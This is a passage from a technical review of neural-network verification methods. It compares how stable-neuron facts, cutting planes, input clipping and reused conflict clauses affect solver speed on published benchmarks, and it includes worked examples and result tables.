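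| VeriNet | 300 seconds | 1.65 | 81 | 102 |

α,β-CROWN, a branch-and-bound verifier that won the 2021 and 2022 competitions, verified only 11 more properties. Its speedup ranged from 1.12 on the network that shrank least to 2.52 on the one that shrank most. The average of 1.52 gives every network equal weight, including those that were already quick to verify. Adding up the average times for the 12 networks gives 435 seconds before reduction and 324 after, a speedup of 1.34.

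The paper lists the reduction times separately and does not say whether the speedups include them. If the speedups do not include them, adding the reduction times would lower the average speedup for α,β-CROWN from 1.52 to about 1.40. The speedup for the largest network would fall much more, from 2.52 to about 1.56, because reduction takes 3.5 seconds and the verification that follows takes only 5.7 seconds.

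VeriNet's total rose by 25.9%, but 18 of its 21 additional properties came from two networks that it could not load in their original form. On the six networks it could load, the total rose from 81 to 84, or 3.7%. Most of the gain therefore came from converting the networks to a simpler format. The paper does not report a test of VeriNet on networks that REDNet had converted but not reduced, which would have separated the effects of conversion and reduction. VeriNet ran faster on all six networks that it could originally load, by factors of 1.1 to 3.3.

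After reduction, PRIMA verified 37 more properties, an increase of 60.6%. Only one of these came from a network it could not run before. Another 21 came from two residual networks trained on CIFAR-100, where the original PRIMA had timed out on every query. With reduction, it verified those 21 in a few minutes each on average. These 21 results are the paper's best evidence that removing stable neurons can make an impractical query practical.

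PRIMA's average speedup of 1.99 is less representative because two of its nine networks sped up by factors of about 5, while the other seven averaged 1.13. On one of those seven, PRIMA slowed down, from 228 seconds to 282. PRIMA rules out the wrong labels one at a time and stops when it fails to rule one out. On the smaller network, it ruled out labels on which it had previously failed, so it ran longer but verified 14 properties instead of 5.

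### Why the gains vary so much

These experiments measure how much a set of facts helps a particular solver, and the same facts could be useless to another. Xu and colleagues note that leading SMT-based verifiers already avoid splitting stable neurons. *Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks* (2026) points out that general-purpose global optimisers usually combine several bound-tightening methods.

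One of Yang and colleagues' digit classifiers, with 1,200 hidden neurons, shows how large this effect could be. The query allowed only the brightest pixels in one image to change. Interval arithmetic proved that 472 neurons were stable, and adding symbolic propagation raised this to 1,176. The better analysis would therefore have given 704 new facts to a solver that used only intervals, but none to a solver with symbolic propagation built in.

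The facts that REDNet used probably gave α,β-CROWN no new information, since they came from CROWN, a simpler version of the bounding method that α,β-CROWN uses. The speedup more likely came from the smaller matrices α,β-CROWN worked with each time it bounded a subproblem. PRIMA benefits more from a smaller network because it relies on DeepPoly, whose running time grows with the cube of the layer width.

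Rewriting the network can also change verification time for reasons unrelated to the facts. REDNet turns convolutional layers, which reuse the same few weights across an image, into fully connected layers, which can be slower to compute. The new structure can also lead α,β-CROWN and VeriNet to split on different neurons, which may make a particular query faster or slower largely by chance.

The choice of solver affects verification time even when every run uses the same bound-tightening procedure. Tjeng and colleagues ran their verifier on the same digit classifier with three MILP solvers. The average time per image was 3.5 seconds with Gurobi, and 19 and 36 seconds with the free solvers Cbc and GLPK, respectively. Some of the difference may come from computing the bounds, which also requires linear programming.

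The difficulty of the queries can distort an average in either direction. If bounds alone settle nearly every query, as in Tjeng and colleagues' main test, the results show little about how facts affect a long search. An average speedup usually includes only queries that the solver finishes both with and without the facts, so it omits those it can finish only with them, where the gain may be largest. Reporting both the speedup and the number of queries solved, as the REDNet paper does, is more informative than reporting either alone.

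The size of the input region also affects how many neurons are stable. For the same kind of digit query, Yang and colleagues' analysis fixed 1,176 of the 1,200 neurons when few pixels could change, 790 when more could, and 250 with the largest region they tried. An experiment that uses only small perturbations will therefore make facts look easier to find than they are on larger regions.

### Work since REDNet

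Removing stable neurons is now routine, so recent papers often include it without measuring its effect. *Interior-Point Vanishing Problem in Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Verification* (2025) calls the removal of inactive neurons "a popular preprocessing" and applies it in every experiment, using bounds from α-CROWN. *Order-2 Tightness of Block-Sparse SOS Relaxations for One-Layer ReLU Network Verification* (2026) uses interval arithmetic to remove both kinds of stable neuron before setting up the main problem. No one seems to have published a rerun of REDNet's comparison on the verifiers of 2025 or 2026.

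The closest recent equivalent is Shmuel and Katz's 2026 test of joint constraints in Marabou. Both versions of Marabou had DeepPoly, so the improvement suggests that a preliminary analysis can still help a modern solver when it supplies information the solver does not already compute. The result is weak evidence about simple activity facts, though, because joint constraints describe how neurons behave together.

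Researchers also use bound tightening to help MILP solvers with related problems. *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks* tested Gurobi on three problems that involve optimising over a trained network rather than verifying one. The researchers rescaled the network's weights, which makes the big-M constants smaller without changing the output, and used linear programs to tighten the bounds. Sosnin and Tsay (2024), in *Scaling Mixed-Integer Programming for Certification of Neural Network Controllers Using Bounds Tightening*, tighten bounds for networks that control a physical system over several time steps. Bounds matter more here because each step's output affects the next step's input, so an early error can grow over later steps.

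*Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) goes further than REDNet by removing neurons that are only almost stable. It runs sample inputs through the network to find neurons that stay in the same state for nearly all of them, for example at least 99%. It then changes the biases of selected neurons to make them stable, removes the inactive ones and merges neurons that behave similarly. This can shrink a network that has few truly stable neurons, but it also changes the network's output, which may be acceptable when the network is only an approximate model inside a larger optimisation problem. In verification, a proof about the altered network would apply to the original only if there were also a proven limit on how far their outputs can differ.

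## Experiments with facts found during the search or carried over from earlier queries

A preliminary analysis can fix only the neurons that are stable on the whole input region. Once the search starts splitting, each branch covers fewer inputs, and a neuron that could be active or inactive on the whole region is often stable within a branch. Several recent verifiers look for stable neurons during the search, and some reuse the results in later branches or later queries.

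### How fixing one neuron can stabilise another

*Clip-and-Verify* illustrates this with a network that has two inputs, $x_1$ between −1 and 2 and $x_2$ between −2 and 1. Its two hidden neurons have pre-activations

$$z_1 = x_1 - 7x_2 + 6 \quad \text{and} \quad z_2 = 5x_1 - x_2 - 7.$$

The output is $\text{ReLU}(z_1) - \text{ReLU}(z_2)$, and the property is that it never becomes negative. Over the whole box, $z_1$ ranges from −2 to 22 and $z_2$ from −13 to 5, so both neurons are unstable. Suppose the verifier splits on the first neuron and examines the branch in which it is inactive:

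1. The branch assumes $z_1 \leq 0$, which means that $x_1 \leq 7x_2 - 6$.
2. Since $x_2$ is at most 1, $x_1$ is also at most 1. Since $x_1$ is at least −1, $x_2$ is at least 5/7.
3. In this smaller box, $z_2$ is at most $5 - 5/7 - 7$, or about −2.7, so the second neuron is inactive.

The output is therefore 0 throughout the branch, so the property holds there without another split. The other branch contains a counterexample at $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 1$, where the pre-activations are 1 and 2 and the output is −1.

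The two neurons are in the same layer, so the deduction has to go back from the first neuron to the inputs before it can reach the second. A verifier that only updates later layers after a split would miss this deduction. According to *Clip-and-Verify*, bound-propagation tools usually compute the bounds on hidden neurons once at the start and then update only the output bound. Recomputing every hidden bound for each of perhaps millions of subproblems would take too long.

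### VeriStable

VeriStable, the verifier presented in *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification*, repeats part of the bound tightening during the search. It extends NeuralSAT, which gives each ReLU a true-or-false variable for whether it is active and searches for a combination of values that allows a counterexample. When bound propagation shows that the current combination allows no counterexample, NeuralSAT records a conflict clause, which rules out that combination, and tries another.

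VeriStable adds a stabilisation step before it chooses the next neuron to split:

1. It lists the neurons whose state is still open in the current branch, with their bounds from bound propagation.
2. It sorts them by how close their nearer bound is to zero and keeps the first $k$. In the comparison with other verifiers, $k$ was 64.
3. It writes the network as a MILP, simplified by the choices already made in this branch, and has Gurobi tighten the nearer bound of each selected neuron.
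4. If that bound reaches zero, the neuron is stable and VeriStable moves on. Otherwise it tightens the other bound too.

VeriStable starts with the bound nearer zero because that bound needs only a small improvement to show that the neuron is always active or always inactive. In the paper's example, bound propagation gives one neuron a range of −0.16 to 0.9. VeriStable tightens the lower bound first and raises it to 0, which shows that the neuron is active, so it doesn't need to tighten the upper bound. Another neuron has a range of −0.42 to 0.16. VeriStable lowers its upper bound only to 0.09, so it also tightens the lower bound, to −0.3, and the neuron remains unstable.

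VeriStable also examines many branches in parallel and restarts the search when the number of branches grows too large. After a restart, it chooses neurons in a different order but keeps its conflict clauses.

To test these additions, the researchers generated 38 digit classifiers of varying shapes and combined each with 16 robustness properties. They discarded every problem that α,β-CROWN or another leading verifier, MN-BaB, could solve within 200 seconds, which left 90. No tool could solve 39 of these, so the comparison used the other 51. All 51 properties are true, and queries about true properties tend to benefit most from added facts. The limit was 900 seconds per problem, and the average times count each timeout as about 900 seconds.

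| Version | Problems solved | Average time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| NeuralSAT | 4 | 867 |
| Stabilisation | 6 | 833 |
| Parallel search | 14 | 713 |
| Parallel search and restarts | 17 | 741 |
| Parallel search and stabilisation | 38 | 431 |
| All three | 48 | 330 |

With stabilisation, the original solver solved two more problems and the parallel solver solved 24 more. If the gains from stabilisation and parallel search had only added up, the two together would have solved 16 problems instead of 38. The researchers attribute this to stabilisation making the search tree narrower, so that a fixed number of parallel branches covers more of it.

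The time limit could produce a similar pattern even if the two techniques did not affect each other. Suppose a problem takes 5,000 seconds, stabilisation makes the solver twice as fast and parallel search makes it four times as fast. The solver would need 2,500 seconds with stabilisation alone and 1,250 with parallel search alone, and would time out in both cases, but with both techniques it would finish in 625. The number of solved problems is not enough to tell this effect from a real interaction. Either way, a source of facts can look almost useless if it is tested only on a slow solver.

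The advantage was much smaller on standard benchmarks. Over all six benchmarks in the paper, VeriStable proved 440 properties, α,β-CROWN 432 and NeuralSAT 371. VeriStable's whole lead over α,β-CROWN came from the 51 hard problems, where the researchers ran α,β-CROWN with settings chosen for a different benchmark. On the other five benchmarks combined, the two tools proved 392 properties each. The hard problems also accounted for 44 of the 69 properties in VeriStable's lead over NeuralSAT.

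### Facts that hold in every simulated branch

A verifier can also derive facts about the whole region from trial splits that it may not keep. If a neuron is inactive in both branches of a split, it must be inactive in the parent, because the two branches together cover all of the parent's inputs. For example, the last neuron in the six-ReLU network appears unstable under the LP relaxation but is inactive in all four combinations of active and inactive states for $h_3$ and $h_4$. The solver can then discard those splits and still treat the neuron as inactive throughout the region.

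*Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* uses trial splits mainly to choose which neuron to split next, and collects these facts as a by-product. The researchers tested the method in Marabou with and without the facts. On nn4sys, a benchmark of networks used inside computer systems, Marabou solved 80 queries either way, but the average time fell from 148 seconds to 115 with the facts. On another benchmark, whose properties concern patterns of neuron activity, it solved 47 queries either way, and the average time rose from 3.3 seconds to 3.7 with the facts.

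The researchers left these facts out of their α,β-CROWN version because its bounds can loosen after a split, which they say would make the deduction unsound. But as long as each branch's bounds are valid, a conclusion that holds in both branches also holds in the parent. Looser bounds should only make the method find fewer stable neurons.

### Facts about pairs of neurons

In the *Clip-and-Verify* example, the statement "if the first neuron is inactive, so is the second" is true on the whole region and for any property. In terms of the MILP switches $\delta$ (1 for active, 0 for inactive), it becomes $\delta_2 \leq \delta_1$. A pair of neurons has four possible combinations of states, and ruling out any one of them gives a similar constraint:

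| Combination that no input produces | Constraint |
|---|---|
| Both active | $\delta_1 + \delta_2 \leq 1$ |
| Both inactive | $\delta_1 + \delta_2 \geq 1$ |
| Only the first active | $\delta_1 \leq \delta_2$ |
| Only the second active | $\delta_2 \leq \delta_1$ |

With each constraint, splitting on one neuron also settles a second neuron in one of the branches. Finding all such pairs could take a long time, since the 300 ReLUs of an ACAS Xu network form 44,850 pairs.

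In 2020 Botoeva and colleagues built Venus, a MILP-based verifier that uses these dependencies to reduce the search. The evidence for its successor, Venus2, is mixed. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (Zhou, Brix and colleagues, 2024) reports results for both Venus2 and β-CROWN, the branch-and-bound method inside α,β-CROWN. On one classifier of small colour CIFAR-10 images, Venus2 verified 47.5% of images and β-CROWN 45.5%. On a digit classifier, Venus2 verified 35.5% and β-CROWN 71%, and Venus2 took an average of 148 seconds per image, compared with 3.5 for β-CROWN. The two tools differ in many other ways, so these results do not show how much the dependencies helped.

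### Cutting planes from discarded branches

A branch-and-bound verifier normally discards a branch as soon as it has proved the property there. Zhou and colleagues' method, BICCOS, first extracts a fact from it. If the branch assumed that the neurons in a set $A$ were active and those in a set $B$ inactive, then no counterexample has that combination, and every counterexample satisfies

$$\sum_{i \in A} \delta_i - \sum_{i \in B} \delta_i \leq |A| - 1.$$

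The left side can equal $|A|$ only if every neuron in $A$ is active and every neuron in $B$ is inactive, so the inequality excludes exactly that combination. For example, if the discarded branch had neurons 1 and 3 inactive, the inequality becomes $\delta_1 + \delta_3 \geq 1$. An added constraint that tightens a relaxation in this way is called a cutting plane, or cut. The cut holds throughout the query, but it may not hold for another property.

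In this form, the cut does not help with the rest of the same search tree, because every remaining branch already satisfies it. Each remaining branch separated from the discarded one at some split by taking the opposite choice for that neuron, and one opposite choice is enough to satisfy the inequality. In the example, if the tree splits on neuron 1 first, every branch where neuron 1 is active has $\delta_1 = 1$, and the only other remaining branch has $\delta_3 = 1$.

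BICCOS therefore tries to shorten the cut. It estimates how much each split contributed to the proof, removes some that seem to have contributed little, and computes the bound again. If the new bound still proves the property, the shorter combination gives a stronger cut, and BICCOS tries to shorten it further. If the inactivity of neuron 3 alone proves the property, the cut becomes $\delta_3 = 1$. This is an ordinary activity fact for the query, and it removes half of every remaining branch in which neuron 3 is undecided.

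BICCOS also explores the shallowest branches first, because branches with fewer splits give shorter cuts. As an optional step, it briefly builds several trees that start with different splits. A cut from one tree can help in another even if it isn't shortened, because branches in the other tree may not have decided any of the same neurons. This may also partly explain why restarts helped VeriStable, which carries its old conflict clauses into a new tree.

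Zhou and colleagues tested the components separately on ten benchmarks with a limit of 200 seconds per image. The table shows the percentage of images verified on five of these benchmarks. The last column is for BICCOS's default mode, which can combine its own cuts with those from a MILP solver.

| Benchmark | No cuts | MILP solver's cuts | Shortened cuts | Shortened cuts, several trees | Default mode |
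|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, CNN-A-Adv | 71.0 | 70.5 | 76.5 | 76.5 | 75.5 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B-Adv | 47.5 | 49.0 | 52.0 | 52.5 | 54.5 |
| oval22 | 66.7 | 83.3 | 73.3 | 70.0 | 86.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 59.5 | 59.5 | 62.5 | 61.5 | 62.5 |
| TinyImageNet | 67.5 | 67.0 | 70.0 | 70.0 | 70.0 |

The shortened cuts improved on β-CROWN without cuts on all ten benchmarks, by between 1.5 and 6.7 percentage points. Building several trees had a much smaller effect, raising the result on two benchmarks, lowering it on four and leaving four unchanged. Zhou and colleagues write that this step raises the result for CNN-B-Adv to 54.5%, but their table gives 52.5% with several trees and 54.5% for the default mode.

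The MILP solver's cuts were very effective on oval22 but gave no benefit on the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet networks, which have between 14.4 and 31.6 million parameters. On networks of that size, a MILP solver may not produce any cuts before time runs out. BICCOS does not need a MILP solver, because it derives its cuts from branches that the verifier has to process anyway.

### Clipping and the 2025 competition winner

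*Clip-and-Verify* turns each split into a limit on the network's inputs and uses it to tighten the bounds on other neurons. The lightweight version, relaxed clipping, shrinks the input box, as in steps 1 and 2 of the two-neuron example. For a constraint $a \cdot x + c \leq 0$ in which $a_i$ is positive, the new upper limit on $x_i$ is

$$x_i \leq \frac{-c - \min \sum_{j \neq i} a_j x_j}{a_i},$$

where the minimum is over the current box. The verifier then recalculates the hidden bounds by putting the smaller box into linear formulas that it has already stored. In one network with about 6,200 hidden neurons, this took 0.3 seconds per subproblem, compared with 10 seconds for a full round of bound propagation.

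The more thorough version, complete clipping, applies the constraint directly to a neuron's bound. In the inactive branch of the example, $z_1$ is at most 0, so subtracting any positive multiple of it from $z_2$ can only raise the result or leave it unchanged. With a multiple of 5, $x_1$ cancels:

$$z_2 \leq z_2 - 5z_1 = 34x_2 - 37 \leq -3.$$

This is the exact maximum, whereas shrinking the box gave only −2.7. The best multiple is always either zero or a value at which one of the inputs cancels, so the verifier can check a short list of values instead of solving a linear program. With several constraints, it adjusts one multiple at a time, which gives a valid bound but not always the best one. One round took 0.0028 seconds on a graphics processor, while Gurobi took 2.47 seconds to compute bounds of similar accuracy.

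On three benchmarks where the verifier splits the input box instead of the ReLUs, the constraints come from the part of the box where the property is still unproved. The table gives the number of subproblems and the total time on the properties each version verified. The relaxed version also changes the order of steps so that clipping happens after each split.

| Benchmark | No clipping | Relaxed clipping | Complete clipping |
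|---|---|---|---|
| lsnc (control systems) | 142.3 million, 115 s | 66.4 million, 98 s | 5.3 million, 84 s |
| ACAS Xu | 7.2 million, 281 s | 2.6 million, 150 s | 1.5 million, 169 s |
| nn4sys | 4.4 million, 1,581 s | 2.3 million, 1,166 s | 2.1 million, 2,846 s |

Relaxed clipping reduced the number of subproblems and the time on every benchmark. Complete clipping always left the fewest subproblems, but on nn4sys it took 80% longer than no clipping. The number of verified properties rose by one on ACAS Xu and did not change on the other two benchmarks.

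Complete clipping was worth the extra work on much harder problems. The researchers tried to prove that controllers for a simulated flying vehicle were stable, with a time limit of three days. Without clipping, the verifier timed out. On the first task, relaxed clipping took 58 hours and complete clipping took 22. On a version with a larger input region, only complete clipping finished, after 29 hours.

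For networks where the verifier splits ReLUs, the researchers also combined clipping with BICCOS. The table shows the number of properties verified.

| Benchmark | Properties tested | β-CROWN | With BICCOS | With clipping | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 119 | 121 | 126 | 131 |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 135 | 138 | 140 | 144 |
| oval22 | 30 | 20 | 25 | 22 | 27 |

Here the combined gain is roughly the sum of the separate gains, unlike with stabilisation and parallel search in VeriStable. One reason may be that β-CROWN was already fast, so fewer of the remaining problems were only slightly too hard for it. The differences are also small enough for the test conditions to matter. In their own paper, Zhou and colleagues reported 125 verified properties for BICCOS on CIFAR-100, four more than in this later test.

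BICCOS and clipping are part of α,β-CROWN, which won VNN-COMP in 2024 and 2025. At the start of a query, α,β-CROWN computes bounds for every neuron, treats the stable ones exactly and considers only the unstable ones for splitting. With clipping, it can also update these bounds during the search. When there are too many unstable neurons, it applies complete clipping only to those that seem most likely to improve the output bound.

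NeuralSAT, which solved every ACAS Xu query in the 2025 competition, also does not need to split a neuron whose bounds already determine its state. Neither verifier would therefore gain much from a list of stable neurons that simple bound propagation can find.

### When a conflict clause is valid in another query

Verification often involves a long series of similar queries about one network. For instance, a verifier may test one perturbation size after another to find the largest that is safe for an image. Most verifiers start each query from scratch, even though the previous search may have ruled out many combinations of neuron states.

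*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) gives a condition under which a later query can reuse those conflict clauses. Both queries must be about the same network, the new input region must lie inside the old one, and every output that violates the new property must also violate the old one. Every counterexample to the new query is then also a counterexample to the old one, so any combination of neuron states that the old query ruled out is still ruled out.

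A query can reuse clauses from an earlier query only if the earlier region contains its own. Suppose a verifier uses binary search to find the largest safe perturbation. It finds a counterexample at 0.02, proves that 0.01 is safe, and then tries 0.015. The new query can reuse clauses from 0.02, but not from 0.01, because only the 0.02 region contains the new one. If the verifier had proved the property at 0.02, it would not need to test 0.015. The useful clauses therefore come from searches that ruled out some branches before finding a counterexample or running out of time.

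Elsaleh and colleagues added this method to Marabou:

1. Marabou stores the clauses from each query under that query's name.
2. A new query comes with a list of the earlier queries whose clauses it may use. Marabou loads those clauses into CaDiCaL, a solver for purely logical formulas.
3. At each branch, after the usual bound propagation, Marabou passes the known neuron states to CaDiCaL.
4. If they contradict a clause, Marabou discards the branch. If a clause leaves only one possible state for another neuron, Marabou fixes that neuron.
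5. When bound propagation rules out a branch, Marabou records the combination of splits as a new clause, unless it already has a shorter clause that covers it.

Unlike BICCOS, this method does not try to shorten clauses. An unshortened clause can still be useful in a new query because the search builds a new tree and may split neurons in a different order. Elsaleh and colleagues expect shorter clauses to work better, but finding them would take extra analysis.

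The first of the three tasks tested was to find the largest safe perturbation for each of 1,000 handwritten digits, to within 0.001. Reusing clauses reduced the average time per image from 315.6 seconds to 233.5, a speedup of 1.35 times, and raised the number of images solved from 160 to 185. For each image, Marabou recorded an average of 107 clauses but used them to discard a branch or fix a neuron only about eight times.

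The second task came from training a network to certify that a spacecraft controller can dock safely. When a query timed out, Marabou cut its input region in half and tried each half with a longer time limit. Both halves lie inside the original region, so all the clauses from the original query still apply. Reusing them cut the average time from 84.1 seconds to 43.9, a speedup of 1.92, and raised the number of queries solved from 489 to all 491. The test excluded 189 easier queries that needed no splitting, but each took at most five seconds, so including them would reduce the speedup only to about 1.88.

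Marabou used the old clauses only 1.7 times per query on average in this second task. Such a large speedup from so few uses is possible if the clauses rule out large branches near the top of the search tree. But some of the speedup could come from another change the researchers made, which lets Marabou keep the encoded network between queries instead of rebuilding it. If the version without clause reuse lacked this change, the comparison would overstate the effect of the clauses.

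The third task was to find a small set of pixels that is enough to determine how a network classifies a traffic sign. Only 70 of 1,000 images produced clauses that a later query could use. On those 70, reuse reduced the average set from 848.5 pixels to 844.2. For about the first 20 seconds, the version without reuse was sometimes slightly ahead, probably because recording clauses takes time. Reuse is therefore most promising when many queries have nested input regions and are hard enough for the search to produce clauses.

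### Reuse after the network has changed

Conflict clauses may stop being true when someone compresses the network, for example by rounding its weights or removing connections. Even if the input region and the property stay the same, the neurons compute different functions, so the condition that Elsaleh and colleagues give no longer holds.

MUC-G4, a method published in 2025, uses the proof for a neural network to help verify a compressed version of it. It writes both networks as SMT formulas. From the original network's proof, it extracts minimal unsatisfiable cores, which are sets of constraints that cannot all hold together but could if any one were removed, and uses them to guide the proof for the compressed network. These cores only suggest where to look for a contradiction, so the solver has to check each one against the new weights before relying on it.

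Other methods reuse the order of splits. Elsaleh and colleagues cite IVAN, which starts verifying a modified network with the case splits that worked well on the original. The reused order needs no check because any order of splits gives a correct answer, though a poor one can slow the search.

Some clauses do remain true after small changes to the network, and it is sometimes possible to calculate how large those changes can be. In the two-neuron example, the second neuron is inactive whenever the first is. Suppose compression changes every weight and bias by at most $\varepsilon$. Both inputs lie between −2 and 2, so each pre-activation changes by at most $5\varepsilon$. If the compressed first neuron is inactive, the original $z_1$ was at most $5\varepsilon$. Since $z_2 = 5z_1 + 34x_2 - 37$, the original $z_2$ was at most $25\varepsilon - 3$, and the compressed one is at most $30\varepsilon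 - 3$. So the clause remains true for any change smaller than 0.1. Rounding the weights to two decimal places would be safe, but removing a connection with a weight of 5 would require a new check.

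## Measurements of what the preliminary analysis costs

Many published speedups exclude the time spent finding the facts. Interval arithmetic takes a fraction of a second on a small network, but a full set of integer programs can take hours, so excluding this time can make a method look faster when it is slower overall.

### Counting the optimisation problems

An analysis that optimises both bounds solves two problems per neuron, so a network with two hidden layers of 800 neurons needs 3,200. If the inputs form a box, the 1,600 problems for the first layer are trivial, because interval arithmetic already gives exact ranges. Each of the 1,600 problems for the second layer includes the whole first layer.

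The problems for one layer can run in parallel, but those for the next layer depend on the resulting bounds. Extra processors therefore help wide networks more than deep ones. A network with ten layers of 100 neurons requires solving only 2,000 problems, but in ten successive batches. With 1,600 processors, the wide network would need one round of solving after its first layer, and the deep network nine.

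Computing a neuron's lower and upper bounds at the same time can waste some work, because the analysis can no longer skip the lower bound when the upper bound shows that the neuron is inactive.

Grimstad and Andersson point out that analyses that use limits on the network's output may benefit from a second pass, because tighter bounds in later layers can then tighten those in earlier layers. Each extra pass requires solving another full set of problems.

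### Linear programs compared with exact bounds

Badilla and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of bounding methods, on their 96 digit classifiers. They trained each of four architectures, including the two just described, with two kinds of regularisation (a penalty on large weights) at three strengths, and then set all weights below one of four thresholds to zero. For every neuron they computed the norm-based bound, the LP bound and the exact bound from an integer program. They gave Gurobi up to an hour for each bound.

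The time limit of one hour per bound is generous. If every integer program for the second layer of the wide network ran for the full hour, solving them one after another would take 67 days.

The LP bounds were usually close to the exact ones and took far less time to compute. Badilla and colleagues show the times only as graphs, without an average ratio. Linear programs had the largest speed advantage on deep networks when training used L1 regularisation, which penalises the sum of the absolute values of the weights, and on shallow networks when it used L2, which penalises the squares. Setting more weights to zero reduced the exact method's time more steeply than that of the linear programs.

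Badilla and colleagues then tested how much the bounds helped with verification. They paired one network of each architecture with one image of each digit, which gave 40 queries, and ran each query with all three kinds of bound. Gurobi had an hour to find the change to the image that most favoured a wrong label. It solved the most queries to optimality with the exact bounds, followed by the LP bounds and then the norm-based ones. But when they also counted queries where Gurobi came within 1% of the optimum, the LP bounds did best overall.

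The 1% measure is the more relevant of the two for verification, because the verifier only has to determine whether the largest possible advantage for a wrong label is above or below zero. If the best value found and the proved limit are within 1% of each other, they have the same sign, which settles the query.

The best choice of bounds varied with the architecture. On the shallower networks, the norm-based bounds worked about as well as the others, although they take almost no time to compute. On the network with two layers of 800 neurons, the LP bounds did better than the exact ones. Tighter bounds shouldn't make a query harder in principle, but they can change the order in which Gurobi branches, and with only ten images per architecture, a few searches that happened to be slow could reverse the ranking. On the deepest networks, the exact bounds gave the best results.

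Badilla and colleagues did not include the time spent computing bounds in the verification times, noting that its importance depends on how often someone will reuse the bounds. Their comparison therefore measures how useful each kind of bound is once it has been computed. Including the computing time would further favour the faster methods. They recommend LP bounds as a general rule.

### A study of 1,080 networks

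Plate, Hahn and colleagues tested LP-based tightening on a much larger set of networks in *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks*. The networks had two inputs, one to ten hidden layers, and 25 or 50 neurons per layer. Each approximated one of three functions with several local minima. Two thirds used a clipped ReLU, which also caps the output and needs two switches instead of one.

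The task was to find the input that gives the network's lowest output, with a time limit of 300 seconds. This is optimisation, not verification. A verifier can stop once it knows whether the lowest safety margin is positive, but an optimiser has to find the exact minimum.

Compared with interval arithmetic, the linear programs roughly halved the width of the pre-activation ranges and raised the share of stable neurons by 5.5 percentage points. On problems that Gurobi solved with both sets of bounds, solving time fell to 0.57 of the original (geometric mean).

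The number of problems solved rose only from 911 to 912, probably because a speedup of this size helps only with problems that were already close to the 300-second time limit. If each problem takes 0.57 of its original time, the newly solved problems are those that originally needed between 300 and about 526 seconds. Few problems will fall in that interval if solving times range from under a second to many hours.

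The paper gives no times for the tightening, and the ratio appears to compare only the solving times that followed. The largest networks have 500 hidden neurons, so tightening their bounds takes about 1,000 linear programs, which could well take longer than solving an easy optimisation problem. The result therefore shows that tighter bounds make Gurobi faster, but not that computing them saves time overall. Plate and colleagues did not test exact bounds, because they expected the time spent solving the integer programs to quickly outweigh the time saved.

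Rescaling the weights to shrink the big-M constants reduced solving time only to 0.94 of the original when used alone. Combining it with linear programs reduced the time to 0.47 of the original, but Gurobi solved 299 problems instead of 303. Plate and colleagues suspect that a few problems with exceptionally large speedups account for much of that average reduction.

### When an analysis pays for itself

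Several queries can share the cost of one analysis if its facts hold for all of them. Suppose that the analysis takes $T_{\text{analysis}}$, and that a query takes $T_{\text{without}}$ on average without the facts and $T_{\text{with}}$ with them. For $n$ queries, the total is $n\,T_{\text{without}}$ without the analysis and $T_{\text{analysis}} + n\,T_{\text{with}}$ with it. The analysis therefore saves time when

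$$n > \frac{T_{\text{analysis}}}{T_{\text{without}} - T_{\text{with}}}.$$

For example, suppose that an analysis takes 600 seconds and reduces the average solving time from 100 seconds to 57, the same ratio that Plate and colleagues measured. Each query then takes 43 fewer seconds on average, and $600/43$ is about 13.95, so the analysis saves time overall if there are at least 14 queries. The total for 13 queries would be 1,341 seconds with the analysis and 1,300 without it, while the total for 14 would be 1,398 seconds with it and 1,400 without. If the facts don't make the average query faster, the analysis won't save time overall for any number of queries.

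The averages have to cover all the queries, including those that the facts don't speed up. Facts tend to help more when the property is true. If half of the queries in the example had counterexamples and took 100 seconds either way, the average saving would fall to 21.5 seconds, and it would take 28 queries to recover the time spent on the analysis. Timeouts can also distort the calculation, because a run stopped at the time limit gives only a lower bound on the time the query needed.

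Queries can share facts only if the facts were proved for a region that contains the inputs of every query. Nine queries that each test a different wrong label for the same image can use the same bounds, but queries about nine different images usually need nine analyses. In that case $n$ is 1 for each analysis, and the facts have to save more time on a single query than they took to find. Proving facts over a larger region lets more queries share them, but the bounds are usually looser, as Tjeng and colleagues found with bounds that covered every possible image.

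The rule can also compare two analyses. The numerator is then the extra time the more thorough analysis takes, and the denominator is the extra solving time it saves.

Few papers report both the tightening time and the solving time, but Grimstad and Andersson did so in 2019. They used Gurobi on pairs of trained networks to minimise the output of one while holding the output of the other at a fixed value. They solved five problems of each size, with a limit of 600 seconds that included the tightening. Each entry in the table gives the average tightening time plus the average solving time, in seconds. The integer programs had a limit of one second each.

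| Inputs | Hidden neurons per network | Interval arithmetic | Linear programs | Integer programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60 | 0.07 + 0.42 | 0.29 + 0.30 | 3.8 + 0.24 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.08 + 3.5 | 0.40 + 1.6 | 7.7 + 1.2 |
| 5 | 110 | 0.16 + 204 | 2.3 + 138 | 96 + 13 |
| 6 | 160 | 0.29 + 433 | 6.0 + 295 | 196 + 78 |

As the networks grew, the method with the lowest total time changed from interval arithmetic to linear programs and then to integer programs. With three inputs, Gurobi's own bound tightening probably made the extra work unnecessary. With six inputs, Gurobi solved two of the five problems after interval arithmetic, three after linear programs and all five after integer programs.

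By the break-even rule, the integer programs for the networks with four inputs would make up for the extra time they took over linear programs only if at least 18 similar problems shared the bounds. For the networks with six inputs, they made up for it on the first problem.

Grimstad and Andersson also planned production at an offshore oil field, using ten networks to model the flow through wells and pipelines. With networks that had two hidden layers each, LP bounds took 1.6 seconds to compute, but Gurobi could not solve the main problem within an hour. Exact bounds that also used the limits on the networks' outputs took 613 seconds to compute, and Gurobi then solved the main problem in 20 seconds.

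In a version with deeper networks, tightening took 3,543 seconds and solving took 57 when each integer program had a time limit of 60 seconds. Without the time limit, tightening took 10,161 seconds and solving took 5. The extra 6,618 seconds of tightening saved 52 seconds of solving, so the tighter bounds would have to be used for 128 problems before they saved time overall. Someone who plans production again every day might solve that many, but the bounds can be reused only if the later problems stay within the limits that the bounds assumed. The tests used Gurobi 8.1, so the times are out of date, and a newer version might change how many problems each method needs before it saves time.

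### Regularisation makes both steps faster

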